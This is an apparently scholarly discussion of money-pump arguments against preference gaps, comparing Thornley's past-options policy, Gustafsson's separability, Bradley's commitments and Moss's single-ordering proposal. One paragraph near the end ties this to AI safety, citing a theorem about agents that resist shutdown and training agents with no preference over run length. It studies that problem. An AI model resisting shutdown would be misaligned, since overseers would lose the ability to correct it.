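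In the pump that puts the bad offer first, the candidate with cyclic preferences among the three professorships has already refused the associate post by the last node. The policy then forbids the assistant post, which is worse than the associate one, so the candidate must keep the full professorship despite preferring the assistant post. Gustafsson regards choosing against one's preference at the moment of choice as irrational. For preference gaps, the policy can protect against the pump without requiring such a choice.

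If an agent can't foresee its later options, the policy can forbid all of them. Suppose an agent gives up law at 10 to become a poet, but the poetry post unexpectedly disappears and leaves only law at 9 and law at 8. The policy forbids both because they are worse than law at 10. The agent should take law at 9, so the policy needs an exception for such cases. Thornley can attribute the loss to missing information rather than to the agent's preferences.

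### The policy in four trees

The table shows what the policy does in each tree, for an agent that knows the tree in advance.

| Tree | Choices the policy forbids | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A− after trading away A | A or B |
| Double-souring | A− after trading away A; B− after refusing B | A or B |
| Precaution | A−− after refusing A−; B− after refusing B | A or B, if the agent also rejects A− at node 1 |
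| Single-sweetening | None | A, B or A+ |

The double-souring tree makes it unclear what counts as turning an option down. In the career version, the agent refuses B at node 1 if it keeps A. In the holiday puzzle, nobody offers the agent a finished holiday on Monday, and putting $50 in the safari box only rules out the scuba holiday with money. To cover this case, the policy must count an option as turned down if the agent could have reached it on the branch it didn't take.

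In the precaution pump, the policy rules out the later choices that gave the agent reason to accept A−. At node 4 the agent must refuse B− and keep A, so it can safely refuse B at node 3. At node 2 it must refuse A−−. Refusing A− at node 1 therefore leads to A or B.

The policy doesn't itself forbid A− at node 1, because the agent hasn't yet turned anything down. An agent that compares whole plans rejects A−, since another plan leads to A. Precautionary backward induction gives the same answer if the choices the policy forbids count as irrational. But an agent that treats its own later choice as a gamble may still accept A− if it thinks it is likely enough to become a poet.

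The policy has the same limitation in the single-sweetening tree. It allows an agent to keep law at 10 and miss out on law at 11, because the agent hasn't *previously* turned down law at 11. To avoid missing the upgrade, the agent has to consider future options as well as past ones.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule that does both. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable among those still available and picks any that no other such plan dominated earlier. In the single-sweetening tree, the agent may not keep A but may trade and then take either B or A+. In the single-souring tree, the agent may not take A− at node 2 because the plan leading to A dominated the plan leading to A− at the start.

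The essay proves that an agent that follows the rule, knows the tree and has Suzumura consistent preferences never ends up with something worse than it could have had by another plan. This holds even for a naive agent, and also for one using a form of backward induction that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. When a later choice is open, the latter agent solves the tree separately for each way it might choose, then follows the solution it likes best. Without the clause about earlier dominance, the same procedure doesn't guarantee safety, because A− can become acceptable once A is gone. The essay extends its results to trees with chance events, where the agent avoids dominated plans but may still be unlucky.

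### Habit or requirement

Gustafsson discusses a close relative of the past-options policy, the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows the plan it has adopted as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. The two policies can differ in what they allow. If an agent in the single-sweetening tree has planned to become a poet, it must keep poetry at node 2 under the Conservative Approach, whereas the past-options policy also allows it to take law at 11. And if an agent trades away law at 10 without any plan, it must refuse law at 9 under the past-options policy, but not under the Conservative Approach, because it has no plan to follow.

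Either rule is compatible with separability if agents follow it only as a habit, but not if rationality requires it. Gustafsson accepts that a rational requirement to follow the Conservative Approach would block the argument for the precaution principle, and so the precaution pump.

But Gustafsson doesn't think it is a requirement. Suppose an agent planned to keep law at 10 and has reached node 4 of the precaution pump, where it can have law at 10 or poetry at 9. At the start, its only reason to reject the plan ending with poetry at 9 was that it could have had poetry at 10. That option is gone, so the reason no longer applies. Taking poetry at 9 would make its refusal of poetry at 10 look like a mistake, but it made that mistake at node 3.

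Following the past-options policy as a habit protects the agent from loss but doesn't affect Gustafsson's proof of the precaution principle. To block the proof, a defender of the policy has to treat it as a requirement and reject separability.

Hedden's view that only one's present state of mind matters helps motivate separability but isn't quite enough to establish it. An agent's memory of turning down law at 10 is part of its present state of mind, so a requirement that responds to that memory could be consistent with Hedden's view. Ruling out such a requirement takes the stronger principle that only present *preferences* determine what it is rational to choose. A defender of gaps has some reason to resist this principle, because an agent's preferences don't settle what to do when it faces a gap.

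The sunk-cost objection also has less force here than usual. Someone who sits through a dreadful film because they paid for the ticket does something they would now prefer not to do. Under Thornley's assumptions, the past-options policy never makes an agent act against its current preferences. It uses the past only to decide between options that those preferences leave open, and it prevents a loss that the agent foresaw. Gustafsson can answer that a way of breaking ties can be harmless without being compulsory. That is a good objection to requiring the policy, but it gives the agent no reason to stop following it.

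A habit of following the past-options policy may be enough for Thornley's purposes. Philosophers usually offer money pumps to show that preference gaps are irrational, but some writers on AI safety use them to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't have gaps. This prediction assumes that such agents won't adopt anything like the past-options policy, which Thornley finds doubtful because the policy prevents losses without requiring agents to act against their preferences. Even if separability is a correct principle of rationality, it doesn't follow that artificial agents will choose as if their past options had never existed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that Thornley's own theorem about agents that resist being shut down assumes menu-independence, on which preferences between two options don't change with the other options available. Menu-independence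 excludes the first defence but not the past-options policy. Thorstad also reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose at random between longer and shorter runs, aiming to give them no preference between runs of different lengths. How an agent handles its gaps can therefore depend on its training as well as on what rationality requires.

### Picking with a commitment

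Bradley tries to make past choices matter while keeping some of what makes separability attractive. The solution starts from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 distinction between choosing and picking. A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans has no reason to choose one over another, and simply picks. Bradley thinks any way of picking will do when an agent is indifferent, but some ways are more rational than others when the agent has a preference gap.

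The agent's preferences apply first, but they don't settle what it may choose when there is a preference gap between its options. At a second layer, the agent should then pick in a way that fits its earlier choices. Bradley builds on Chang's idea that when an agent's existing reasons are not enough to decide between options, it can create a new reason by an act of will.

In the holiday puzzle, the agent makes a commitment when it puts the money in a box, and Bradley compares this commitment to assertion. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to what follows from it, including consequences they haven't noticed. Similarly, the agent can be committed on Monday without having thought about Tuesday. This answers an objection that Bradley finds in Peterson, that planning can't help an agent that doesn't anticipate its later choice.

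The agent should honour the commitment on Tuesday because it has to pick one of the boxes and no preference counts against the one with the money. Bradley compares the commitment to a policy of regular exercise, which has benefits even though there may be no strong reason to exercise on this particular Tuesday. The main argument for the rule is that an agent following it never throws away free money. Bradley supports this by treating the agent as undecided between complete rankings, each of which leads to consistent choices over time, but leaves a general proof for later work.

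Bradley says the solution satisfies separability if separability applies only to choosing, not to picking. Gustafsson's principle is broader, because it concerns whether taking an option is irrational, however the agent comes to take it. Bradley leaves open whether the commitment makes taking the box with the money obligatory or recommends it in some weaker way. If taking it is obligatory, what is irrational on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday, and separability in Gustafsson's sense is false. If the recommendation is so weak that taking the other box isn't irrational, the money pump can still proceed. The two layers explain how an agent can have preference gaps and behave sensibly, but they don't avoid the dispute over separability.

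### Adopting one ordering

Sarah Moss considers preference gaps that come from unclear evidence, where a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. Critics say that such an agent will inevitably pass up sure money when it has to make decisions at several times. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss responds that these cases support the claims behind this way of representing belief.

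On Moss's proposal, as Bradley describes it, an agent making a decision identifies with one of the complete orderings that its attitudes allow, and does what is best on that ordering. In the career example, an agent that adopts the weighting that favours pay and sticks to it ends with law at 10 in the single-souring, double-souring and precaution trees, and with law at 11 in the single-sweetening tree. If it instead adopts the weighting that favours fulfilment, it ends as a poet at 10 in all four. Either way, it avoids the missed upgrade that the past-options policy allows.

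Bradley points out that this is compatible with separability. An exact duplicate of the agent on Tuesday would take the same box even if it had made no choice on Monday, because its mind would be made up in the same way. But Bradley thinks the proposal lets a single choice change the agent's attitudes too much. The proposal also rules out reasonable compromises. Suppose the agent could also teach literature, which rates 5 for fulfilment and 5 for pay. Teaching scores 5 on both weightings, behind law on one and poetry on the other. The maximality rule allows it, but an agent that must do what is best on one of the two weightings can never take it.

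Gustafsson has a different objection to any approach on which the agent revises its preferences to follow a plan. Replacing the original preferences to escape a pump doesn't vindicate them. Adopting new preferences is also an option that the original decision tree didn't contain, and an exploiter could make it expensive.

A defender could say that the agent acts on one ordering while remaining undecided between the two. The agent then keeps its preference gap, and the objection about replacing preferences does not apply. But nothing in its preferences prevents it from adopting the other ordering at the next node. Thornley's policy and Bradley's commitments are meant to give it a reason to stay with the first.

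### Whether the gaps close over time

Once an agent has traded law at 10 for poetry, the past-options policy makes it choose poetry over law at 9 from then on. Commenters on Thornley's essay suggested that the agent has in effect acquired a preference, and that the policy may therefore give it complete preferences.

Thornley partly agrees. The agent behaves as if its preferences were complete once, and only once, it has turned down, for every pair of options with a gap between them, something it strictly prefers to one of the two. This might take a very long time or never happen. For example, an agent that has turned down law at 12 will refuse any legal job that pays less, which settles its gaps between those jobs and poetry but leaves open its gap between law at 12 and poetry at 12.

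An observer could still detect gaps. Suppose we know that the agent prefers law at 11 to law at 10. It first picks law at 10 over poetry, then trades it for poetry, and then refuses to trade poetry for law at 11. The policy allows all three choices. But an agent with ordinary indifference between law at 10 and poetry, the kind that any improvement breaks, would have accepted the last offer.

Whether the policy creates new preferences depends partly on what counts as a preference. If preferring B to A− just means reliably choosing it, the agent has acquired that preference. Thornley suggests that a preference could also require taking every opportunity to shift probability from A− to B, which the policy doesn't demand. A commenter replied that an exploiter could then use lotteries. Suppose that after giving up law at 10, the agent can choose a lottery with an 80% chance of law at 9 and a 20%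 chance of poetry, or one with these chances reversed. The first lottery scores 5.12 and 4.08, while law at 10 scores 6 and 4. Law at 10 isn't strictly better because its second score is lower, so the policy allows the agent to take the first lottery. The agent would then probably end up with law at 9, having given up law at 10. The policy forbids such a lottery only if the chance of law at 9 is above five-sixths.

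This weakens the claim that the policy prevents the agent from ever ending up with a soured option. However, the agent could have chosen the same gamble over law at 10 in a single decision without violating the maximality rule, so any loss comes from a gamble that was acceptable from the start.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives formal limits on how far gaps can close under its related rule. It argues that no gaps close if the agent knows the whole tree. For example, once a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay. Gaps also stay open if the tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought, as long as no new options appear. If new options do appear, some gaps may close, but the agent can still choose freely between options that it can't compare if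 it strictly prefers nothing else to any of them.

The essay also gives a minimum number of options between which choice stays open, but this result assumes that comparability is transitive. The career example violates this assumption because the agent can compare law at 10 with a miserable life of poetry at a fulfilment of 1, and that life with poetry at 10, but can't compare law at 10 with poetry at 10.

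A commenter objected that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the beginning, since the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The reply is that several plans were permissible when it picked. This is a good answer if the aim is to show that an agent can have a preference gap without being exploited, but it is less helpful if the aim is for the agent to remain open to either option after it has started to act.

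An agent that remembers all its past options can also end up with no permitted choice. Suppose it once turned down law at 12 to become a poet, and years later turned down poetry at 12 to return to law. If it then unexpectedly has to choose between law at 9 and poetry at 9, the past-options policy forbids both. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case, because the agent didn't foresee the choice. An agent that keeps facing new offers therefore needs a rule for when to disregard old options, and any such rule gives up some of the policy's intended protection.
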